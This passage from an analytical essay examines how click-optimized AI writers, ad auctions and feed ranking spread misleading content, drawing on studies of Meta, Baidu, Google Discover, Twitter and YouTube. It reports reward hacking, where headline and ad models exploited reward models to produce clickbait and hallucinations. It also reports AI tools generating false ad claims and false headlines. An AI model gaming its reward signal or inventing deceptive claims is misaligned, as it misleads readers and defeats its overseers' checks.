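The reward model was right about only 57% of new pairs. Some of its errors probably come from noise in the data. With 2,000 showings and a click-through rate of 3%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so some ads were recorded as winners by chance. The writer's predicted score kept rising during training, but its ads eventually became irrelevant or repetitive, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the writer exploiting flaws in the reward model. They used a second reward model and a small number of human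 comparisons to help choose which version to release. People easily notice repetition but might miss a plausible false claim about the product.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained by imitation. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase is wide, from about 0.7% to 13%.

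Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could explain part of the increase in clicks even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

According to a footnote in the paper, click-through rate is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear training signal. The paper reports no results for purchases and no check of whether the ads were accurate. Its limitations section covers creativity, tone and the variety of ads on the platform, but not truthfulness. The test therefore cannot show whether AdLlama's ads misled people more or less often than the ads they replaced.

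The main safeguard was the advertiser, who had to select each text before it could run. Advertisers know their own products and can catch an invented discount. But they also want clicks, at least until they notice that the clicks aren't leading to sales. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could include how likely advertisers are to select a text. That would train the language model to write text that appeals to the advertisers who are supposed to check it.

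AdLlama learned from a single batch of older ads, not from the results of its own ads. Jiang and colleagues propose training it on those results as a next step.

### Personalized headlines at Baidu

The Chinese internet company Baidu has automated more of the process. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a feed with over 100 million daily users. A language model writes a set of headlines for each article or video. It was trained using a reward model that learned from 8 million pairs of headlines. A bandit algorithm then tests the new headlines against the editor's original. Once the headlines have enough clicks, a ranking model picks one for each user, based on features such as age, gender, education, estimated spending and recent interests.

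Baidu tested several versions of the system against the original headlines:

| System | Change in click-through rate | Change in reading or viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Writer that imitates past high-click headlines | −1.50% | Not reported |
| The same writer, with a bandit choosing | +1.37% | +0.33% |
| Writer trained with the reward model, with a bandit choosing | +2.28% | +0.60% |
| Full system, with a ranking model choosing for each user | +2.57% | +0.87% |

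Selection improved the result more than better writing did. Adding a bandit to the imitation model raised the result by 2.87 percentage points, and replacing that model with one trained for clicks and other goals added another 0.91 points.

The paper describes no step at which a person reads the new headlines before users do. Accuracy depends on another model, which checks during training whether each headline is safe and consistent with its source. Chen and colleagues call this check a hard constraint, which normally means that a headline that fails is out, however well it does otherwise. But in their formula the check is one term in a weighted sum:

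reward = predicted clicks + λ₁ × length score + λ₂ × faithfulness + λ₃ × novelty

The faithfulness term is 1 for a headline that passes the check and a lower penalty value for one that fails. If the penalty value is −1 and the term's weight, λ₂, is 2, failing the check lowers the reward by 4 points. With the other terms equal, a headline that fails still gets a higher reward than one that passes if its click term is more than 4 points higher. The system caps the click term, so a large enough λ₂ would prevent this, but the paper gives neither λ₂ nor the cap. A false headline that the checking model mistakenly passes loses no points.

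On average, the check kept the headlines closer to their sources. Chen and colleagues trained another version without it and compared the two offline. Without the check, the predicted click score rose from 11.38 to 12.79, but a measure of how well the source supported the headlines fell from 80.17 to 47.32. The researchers call this reward hacking and describe the new headlines as clickbait or hallucinations. The version with the check also did better on the support measure than the imitation model, which scored 75.66.

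This comparison is strong evidence that training for predicted clicks can favour unfaithful headlines when nothing penalizes them. It is weaker evidence about readers, because nobody measured real clicks on those headlines. The headline-writing model may have learned to exploit errors in the reward model rather than weaknesses in readers.

Personalization could make misleading headlines harder to find. Chen and colleagues note that one group of users might prefer headlines that arouse curiosity while others prefer informative ones. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiments, dark patterns had a much larger effect on people with less education. A ranking model that uses education as a feature could learn to show a misleading headline mainly to the people it misleads, and an editor looking at the feed might never see that headline.

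### Reading time as a test for clickbait

Chen and colleagues argue that the headlines are not mere clickbait, because people spent more time on the content and also clicked more. The paper does not define what the 0.87% increase measures, so it is unclear whether the figures support this argument.

If the 0.87% increase in time refers to each user's total time, then time rose less than clicks, which increased by 2.57%. With the same number of showings, the average click would have led to about 1.7% less reading or viewing. The paper also reports 0.79% more "effective impressions", and if these are extra showings, the decline is about 2.4%. Some of the additional readers may have left quickly because the headline had misled them, or just because they were less interested. If the 0.87% is instead the increase in time per item opened, people stayed longer after each click and the argument is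 much stronger.

Even then, an average can hide a small number of misleading headlines. Some readers may also stay longer because they are looking for something the headline promised but the article does not contain. Baidu could learn more by comparing how long people stay after clicking different headlines for the same article, since its bandit already shows different headlines to different users. Asking readers whether the article matched the headline would be a more direct test.

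### AI headlines in Google Discover

Google Discover is a personalized feed of articles in Google's smartphone app. Android Authority (2025) reported in December that Discover was replacing some publishers' headlines with AI-written ones. Google called this a "small UI experiment". Some of the new headlines were wrong. According to The Decoder, Discover used "Steam Machine price revealed" for an Ars Technica article whose original headline told readers not to expect console prices for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer.

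The headline broke Google's rules against clickbait. PC Gamer, which complained that Discover had rewritten its headlines too, pointed out that Google tells publishers not to write "release date revealed" above articles that do not reveal one.

Google nevertheless kept its AI-generated headlines in Discover, telling The Verge in January 2026 that they were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction", 9to5Google reported. Discover had given one of 9to5Google's articles the false headline "Qi2 slows older Pixels", when the article had only advised readers not to expect faster charging from a new wireless charger. A notice that AI had generated the text and could make mistakes appeared only under "See more". Another headline, "US reverses foreign drone ban", promoted an article that reported the opposite, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for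 news SEO*.

There is no public evidence that these headlines were selected based on clicks. They may be ordinary summarizing errors, since shortening a headline can easily remove a "don't". User response may instead have influenced whether Google kept the feature as a whole, because Google justified keeping it with a measure of user satisfaction. How well that measure reflects accuracy depends on how Google collected it. Someone who sees "Steam Machine price revealed" and scrolls past has no reason to be dissatisfied, even though the headline is false.

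Google has also tried AI-written headlines in its ordinary search results. It told Columbia Journalism Review that this was a small experiment with no planned rollout, and that it runs tens of thousands of live experiments a year. Google's Discover feed has moved further towards AI-written text. In June, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that the feed appeared to be grouping related articles under a prominent AI summary.

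In October, Google began telling other websites in its guidance to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it (Southern, 2026, *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing*). Nine days later, Southern described Google job listings for teams that would generate and recommend such content (2026, *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*).

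### Automated ads at Meta and Amazon

In June 2026, Meta launched a tool that identifies an advertiser's ads that are performing well, generates new ones based on them, and tests the results. It was initially available only to selected advertisers. Meta said this means "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*).

Such a loop can accumulate small biases even if nobody retrains the language model, just as writers can when they copy winning headlines. An advertiser who reads every ad can interrupt this by rejecting the misleading ones, but a scammer would not want to.

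Advertisers may have less and less to do with the wording of ads. Hale (2026) writes in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* that they will need to provide only context and guidance. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* that Meta announced in October that its business assistant would also be able to generate parts of ads, update their targeting and change their budgets. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes another tool, which makes versions of a video by changing its length, audio, captions or ending. Together, these tools cover most of the work of making and running an ad, but the announcements do not show how often advertisers leave all of it to the software.

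Amazon's Responsive eCommerce Creative also generates and optimizes ads automatically, based on where they appear, the device and what the shopper seems to want. Amazon Ads (2026) reports click-through rate increases of up to 37%, a best case rather than an average. An advertiser can hardly read every version in advance when an ad can change for each placement and shopper.

Meta's evidence of success is an average return of $4.13 for each dollar spent on ads. PPC Land (2026) points out that this average covers more than a million very different campaigns. It is therefore weak evidence about how well any one tool works.

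### Simulated audiences in place of tests

A company could also replace real users with a language model that predicts which version they would click. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, published in August 2026, tried this with Upworthy's headline tests. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click each headline, but its predictions recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on real readers.

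Spotify identifies two conditions for such predictions to replace a real test. The predictions must capture everything about a change that affects what users do (surrogacy), and they must relate to real behaviour in the same way in the new test as in earlier ones (comparability). If both conditions hold, using past tests to correct the predictions can give the right answer. On the Upworthy data, a straight-line correction failed, but more flexible machine-learning methods brought the estimate within sampling error of the real effect.

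Upworthy was close to an ideal case because it had run thousands of similar tests of short texts. A company cannot verify the two conditions for a kind of change it has never tested. For example, past tests may not show whether users will fall for a new way of misleading them or see through it. Updates to the language model can also make an old correction wrong, so the company still has to run some tests on real people.

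More accurate predictions would not stop misleading headlines from winning tests, because a perfect simulation of clicks would choose the same headlines that real clicks do. Replacing users with simulations would also remove other sources of information, such as the complaints that made the errors in Google Discover public.

Spotify recommends a more limited use, filtering out weak ideas before a real test. This could still strengthen selection for clicks considerably. Upworthy's editors used their own judgement to cut 25 drafts to about four. If an accurate click predictor made that cut, the winner would in effect be chosen for clicks from all 25. In the earlier best-of-n example, that would nearly double the gap in misleadingness between the average winner and the average draft. The predictor need not be large. In Jung and An's experiments, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on past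 clicks predicted winners better than any of the leading models they prompted without further training.

Companies could also use simulated readers to help catch misleading headlines before publication. A company would first need to check that the simulated readers' predictions about articles match real readers' expectations. It could then have them predict what each new article contains from its headline.

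## How ad delivery spreads misleading ads

Whoever writes an ad, the platform decides who sees it. When Facebook or Instagram has room for an ad, the advertisers who want to reach that user compete in an auction, which the highest bidder does not always win. According to Instagram's help page *How Instagram ads use machine learning*, Meta calculates a total value score from three things: the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality, and how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. A simple version of the calculation is

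score = bid × predicted response + quality

Suppose two firms pay for clicks on their ads and want to reach the same person. One ad accurately describes an investment fund, and the other falsely promises to double people's money.

| | Honest ad | Misleading ad |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | 100 cents | 60 cents |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 5% |
| Bid × click rate | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents |
| Quality | +0.4 cents | −0.2 cents |
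| Score | 2.4 cents | 2.8 cents |

The misleading ad wins with a 40% lower bid, and the honest firm would have to bid more than 120 cents to beat it. The rule usefully keeps rich advertisers from filling people's feeds with ads that interest nobody, but it counts a click based on a false belief the same as any other.

The quality term is supposed to correct for this. On its page, Instagram lists sensationalized language and feedback from people who hide an ad among the things that affect quality, and says that clickbait does not improve an ad's performance. In the example, that would be true only if the misleading ad's quality were below −0.6 cents. A convincing scam may avoid this penalty, because people have little reason to hide an ad they believe. Predicting purchases instead of clicks would not help much either, because a victim who pays a scammer has also made a purchase.

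### More scam ads for people who click

The predicted response differs between users. If somebody clicked on a similar ad last week and the system now gives them a 10% chance of clicking on the misleading one, its score rises to 5.8 cents. The scammer could then cut the bid to 27 cents and still beat the honest firm. For a user with a predicted click rate of 2%, the misleading ad scores only 1.0 cents and loses. The people most likely to fall for such ads therefore see the most of them, while sceptical users may barely be aware of them.

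Meta's staff knew that a user who clicks on one scam ad tends to see more, because Meta matches ads to people's apparent interests. Reuters reported this in November 2025 from internal documents. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to the copy of the Reuters story in Gulf Times, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the story and later ones based on the same documents.

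### How large the problem was

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That category includes illegal gambling and sexual services, so it covers more than deceptive ads. In a separate document, Meta estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these higher-risk ads.

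Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower because many of the ads were legitimate, but he declined to give a new figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

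A drop in reports could mean that there were fewer scams or that people were less likely to report them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but people who get no response to them may not report ads either.

### Bans and penalty bids

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if this estimate was at least 95%. If the estimates were accurate, 100 advertisers each with a 90% probability of fraud would include about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, and Meta would ban none of them. If Meta's only choices were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if banning one honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as keeping one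 fraudster.

In 2024 Meta began making suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a practice it called "penalty bids". In the example above, suppose the auction treats the scammer's 60-cent bid as 30 cents. The misleading ad then scores 1.3 with an ordinary user and loses to the honest ad, but it scores 2.8 with the person who clicked on a similar ad last week and still wins. A penalty like this could protect most users but not those who most need it. The real size of the penalty is not public, so the example shows only that this is possible.

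Stone said that the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If so, the penalties reduced scams, and the higher prices made up for only part of the revenue Meta lost.

Other rules were more lenient towards large customers. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. In the first half of 2025, Meta did not allow the team that vetted suspicious advertisers to cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

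### A get-rich-quick ad that Meta offered to improve

The system that selects ads can also help write them. At Meta, language models write ad text for advertisers. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters tested the company's controls by creating an ad that asked people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ tool suggested ten variants. One asked whether readers were tired of living paycheck to paycheck and offered a steady income from a "proven system".

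There was no such system. Meta's software suggested running all the variants and spending the money on whichever performed best. Horwitz declined, partly because some of the claims broke Reuters' rules against false statements. His own version reached more than 20,000 users before he ended the test.

Horwitz deliberately wrote an implausible ad, but he did not ask for a false claim about a proven system. The software added a variant with that claim, and an automatic test would have determined whether it stayed. He never ran the variants, so nobody knows whether that one would have won.

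### Legal action in 2026

*Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. California's Santa Clara County and the Consumer Federation of America had filed similar suits earlier that year. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI tools sometimes helped scammers. One of its examples is an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The delivery system would have many versions to choose from, but their number is not evidence of who or what wrote them.

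In September, Meta asked a court to dismiss one of the scam-ad cases. It argued that its terms of service do not promise to perform the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

On December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risk or taken effective measures against it, and suggested that Meta verify its advertisers' identities. Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026) relays an Associated Press report that Meta "firmly" rejects the finding. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's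 worldwide annual turnover.

### Audiences that no advertiser chose

There is stronger experimental evidence that delivery systems produce results nobody requested, though it concerns ordinary ads. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook ads for different jobs with the same target audience and bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

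Facebook's software had evidently predicted who would respond to the ads before anyone did. In another experiment, the researchers made the pictures in ads 98% transparent, so that users saw only white squares, and aimed the ads at all adult US users. The audience was about 60% male when the hidden pictures were of stereotypical interest to men, and about 45% male when they were of stereotypical interest to women. Users could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so the software must have classified the images itself.

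An ad's budget also affected who saw it. The same ad reached an audience that was more than 55% men on a very low budget but less than 45% men on a high one, probably because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, so the low-budget ad lost those auctions.

Ali and colleagues had to infer race from location, using North Carolina voter records, and they caution that their results describe their own ads rather than job or housing ads in general. Their ads were also accurate, so the experiments did not directly test deception. But the same kind of prediction determines who sees a misleading ad, so such an ad could also be shown mostly to one group without the advertiser or anyone at the platform choosing that group.

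Scam ads in Taiwan decreased after it required platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's own experiments there found that, as an unplanned result, its delivery system showed the blocked ads more often in the other countries their advertisers had selected. According to a March 2025 document, both the revenue and the harm had moved elsewhere.

### Why ad tests can mislead advertisers

Advertisers usually cannot use A/B tests on the large ad platforms to learn whether honest wording works as well as exaggeration, because the two ads in a test reach different kinds of people. The platform randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see, but then shows each ad to the eligible users most likely to respond to it.

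Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, use the term "divergent delivery" for when a platform shows the ads in a test to different mixes of users. They observed it in a Facebook test of 14 ads that reached 96,150 users. Most of the ads were recruiting for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of those who saw the ads for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. This gap is small, but gender is one of the few traits that Facebook reports to advertisers, and the audiences may have differed more in traits the researchers could not see.

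Such differences can even reverse a test's result. Suppose an honest ad gets clicks from 10% of people who already like the brand and 2% of everyone else, while a misleading ad gets 9% and 1%. The honest ad has the higher click rate in both groups. But if fans make up 80% of the misleading ad's audience and only 20% of the honest ad's, the advertiser will see click rates of 7.4% for the misleading ad and 3.6% for the honest one, and wrongly conclude that exaggeration works. A language model trained on those clicks would learn the same thing.

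Detroit was not an unusual case. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms and measured how much the audiences in each test differed on many user characteristics. Of these differences, 22% were larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap. In 3,204 tests that compared an ad with no ad, only 0.16% of the differences were that large.

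The researchers, several of whom work for Meta, describe the unevenness as intentional. They argue that advertisers want to know how an ad will perform with the audience Meta would find for it. That purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that anyone intended a particular imbalance. The researchers found no imbalance when both ads had identical settings, such as budget, targeting and placement, but only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest conditions.

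### Who intended the deception

The scammers mean to deceive. An advertiser who approves ten AI-written variants without reading them may not, even if one of them is false.

The part of the delivery system that predicts clicks can work without detecting fraud, though outsiders cannot check whether Meta's models have learned which users are easily fooled. With penalty bids, however, the auction as a whole did use an estimate of fraud, and it still sold space to advertisers who were probably fraudsters according to that estimate.

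Managers set the confidence level the software had to reach before Meta banned an advertiser. They had a legitimate reason for caution, since a mistaken ban can ruin a small business, but they also considered revenue. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. Managers planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. They could accept that many people would be deceived without wanting anyone to be. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to.

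Similarly, nobody had to intend for Taiwan's scam ads to move to other countries, but once staff had documented the effect, letting it continue was a decision.

### What only the platform can measure

The leaked documents are good evidence of what employees estimated and which options managers considered, but weaker evidence of how many scam ads there were, because the estimates depend on Meta's own classifications and Reuters saw only some of the company's records. Searching Meta's public Ad Library is not a reliable check either, because Meta's staff repeatedly searched it for terms that regulators might use and deleted the suspicious ads they found. Stone said that this also removed the ads from Meta's platforms, but the deletions would still make the remaining problem look smaller than it was.

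The published documents don't show how much the delivery system contributed to the spread of scam ads. These ads might be shown 15 billion times a day because misleading ads attract more clicks, or because scammers spend a lot of money. Meta could find out by ignoring predicted response when it ranks ads for a small random group of users, then comparing how many scam ads they and other users see. To measure the effect of personalization, it could take people who have clicked on a scam ad, exclude that click from the predictions for a random half of them, and count the scam ads each half sees over the following month.

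## What engagement ranking promotes and whether it radicalizes users

Platforms also rank the ordinary posts and videos in a feed by how they predict people will respond. Critics argue that ranking by predicted engagement pushes people towards anger, falsehood and political extremes, even if nobody at the company wants that. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful tools for radicalizing people.

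Her claim needs separate evidence that ranking promotes more hostile or extreme content than users would otherwise see, that users watch it, and that watching it changes what they believe. Radicalization here means a shift in beliefs towards an extreme. Many studies also measure affective polarization, which is hostility towards the opposing party.

Most of this research measured anger, hostility or political slant rather than deception, although Facebook's staff also looked for misinformation.

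### Facebook's points for reactions

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and sharing less than before. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, reports that the company responded that December with a plan to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". This metric assigned points to likes, comments and other responses, and took into account the relationships between the people involved. Gizmodo, which published some of the documents, dates the term to January 2018.

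*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that Facebook's ranking counted each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes starting in 2017. Facebook lowered this to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Replies to a post could be worth up to 30 likes.

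Suppose Facebook expected one post to get 1,000 likes and another to get 300 likes and 200 angry reactions. If a like counts for one point and a reaction for five, the second post scores 1,300 and ranks above the first. If anger counts for nothing, the second post scores only 300 and ranks below it. The real system made separate predictions for each user and could use more than 10,000 signals, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

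Facebook gave all the emoji the same weight, on the theory that choosing one took more effort than a like and showed a stronger response. This promoted posts that drew "angry" reactions without anyone having to single out anger. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, suggested that users could click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although the formula would then show them more of it.

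In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions, which its ranking rewarded, were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. After Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions, the data scientists found that users got less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

The published account does not give the size of the reduction. Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not explain all of it. Angry reactions were also rare, at 429 million a week compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At four points per reaction and one per like, "angry" would have added about 1.7 billion points a week, "love" 44 billion and likes 63 billion. The weight could have made a large difference only to posts that drew unusually many angry reactions,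 but those were the posts most likely to be false.

A 2019 report from outside the company, described by Nieman Lab (2021), also found that the switch to meaningful social interactions had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns. Those topics may also have been in the news more, so the ranking change may not explain the whole increase.

### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

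A better comparison is between what the same person would see with and without the ranking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about each tweet.

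The table shows the differences in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
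| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Both feeds depended on whom the person followed, so that choice cannot explain the differences between them. People liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one, so a simple preference for angrier politics does not explain the differences either. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The ranked feed made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because they reasoned that a company that tests whether users return would favour pleasant content.

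The researchers then re-sorted the roughly 20 tweets by how much each person wanted to see them. The ten favourites were less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ten, but mostly because people gave low ratings to tweets from the other side and to attacks on their own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more tweets from their own side. A platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so either method might work differently in a real feed.

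The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The study also compared the feeds at a single moment. Over time, the ranking may have influenced whom people followed and what they posted. That would make the chronological feed angrier too, so the comparison would miss part of the ranking's effect.

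Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison in the summer of 2023, using the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3% vs. 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% vs. 21.5%). It also had larger shares of conservative posts (17.1% vs. 14.6%) and liberal posts (33.0% vs. 32.0%).

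Replacing news organizations with activists might make a feed less accurate, but neither study checked whether posts were true. The conservative tilt may not come from engagement optimization. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, but they also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners.

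### Commenters who moved to more extreme channels

Most research on what people go on to watch concerns YouTube, where the fear is that recommendations lead users down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos and sorted political channels into three groups. The "alt-right" promoted white supremacist ideas, the "alt-lite" flirted with those ideas but denied supporting them, and the "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ.

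Of the people who had at first commented only on videos from the two milder groups, typically about 8% commented on one or two alt-right videos in a later year, and another 3–4% commented on three or more. Among people who had started with ordinary media channels, the figures were about 4% and less than 1%. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on videos from the milder groups.

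This shows that some viewers moved from milder channels to alt-right ones, but not that YouTube caused the move. The milder channels had much larger audiences and became active earlier, which means many future alt-right viewers would have watched them first anyway. Commenting on a video also does not prove that the viewer agrees with it.

To find out whether recommendations could have led people there, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated users who clicked at random. About 4% of those who started at an alt-lite channel found an alt-right one within five clicks on recommended channels, compared with only about 0.05% within five clicks on recommended videos. Even the 0.05% is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than 75% of video recommendations that led to channels outside the study. But the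 recommendations were not personalized, and YouTube might show more extreme videos to someone who has already watched a few.

### Bots trained on one side's videos

In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) tested YouTube's personalized recommendations with 100,000 "sock puppets", automated browsers that imitate users. Each puppet watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum, for 30 seconds each. It then recorded the videos on its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendations from video to video.

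The researchers estimated a video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed C well-known conservative accounts and L well-known liberal ones, then

slant = (C − L)/(C + L)

A video whose sharers followed 30 conservative accounts and 10 liberal ones would score +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1.

The 2022 preprint concluded that YouTube directed users, especially those on the right, to increasingly radical content. The more cautious published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023), found that YouTube recommended videos matching a sock puppet's politics, but that the recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the puppet followed them. It did find that a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise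 problematic channels, mostly for right-leaning puppets.

Those last two findings are compatible, because a small increase in conspiracy videos can leave the average slant almost unchanged. For misleading content, the increase in conspiracy videos matters more than the average. But the puppets accepted every recommendation, which few people do, and their viewing histories were unusually one-sided. They were also not logged in to YouTube, and researchers later found that recommendations followed a viewer's history differently in logged-in and logged-out browsing.

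### What people watched

Browsing records show how real viewers respond to recommendations. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right viewers were about 0.05% of the sample. The group shrank slightly after 2016, although far-right videos' share of total watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%.

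About 41% of far-right views came from links on other websites, and 36% followed another YouTube video. Another 8% came from the YouTube homepage, which also consists largely of recommendations. So up to about 44% of far-right views could have come from recommendations, compared with 41% for centrist videos and 51% for left-leaning ones. If YouTube had been steering people to the far right in particular, the share for far-right videos should have been clearly higher than for the others.

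Far-right videos were also no more common towards the end of long sessions, as they would be if recommendations gradually led viewers to them, and 80% of sessions contained only one video. Viewers who changed political groups from one month to the next moved from right to left more often than from left to right. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube were three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right sites elsewhere, which suggests that they were already interested in such content.

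These records did not show which videos YouTube had recommended. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension that saved both recommendations and views. They followed 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, for a median of 133 days. They used existing expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which presented discredited views sympathetically.

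Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one such channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist channels and 93% of the views of alternative ones. Viewers who had scored high for hostile sexism in a 2018 survey, two years before the study, watched far more of both kinds of channel.

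Chen and colleagues also counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

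Both sides can use these figures, since one visit in 10,000 is very little but 3% of American adults would be more than seven million people. Most of those visits are weak evidence of radicalization, because the alternative category includes Joe Rogan's popular podcast, which made up more than a fifth of the time spent on channels in that category. Only 1% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. However, the conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed earlier because of a recommendation, so they could miss people YouTube had led to these channels before the study began.

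### Bots that copied real viewers

Browsing records cannot show what a person would have watched if they had let the recommender choose. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to find out by using bots to copy real viewers.

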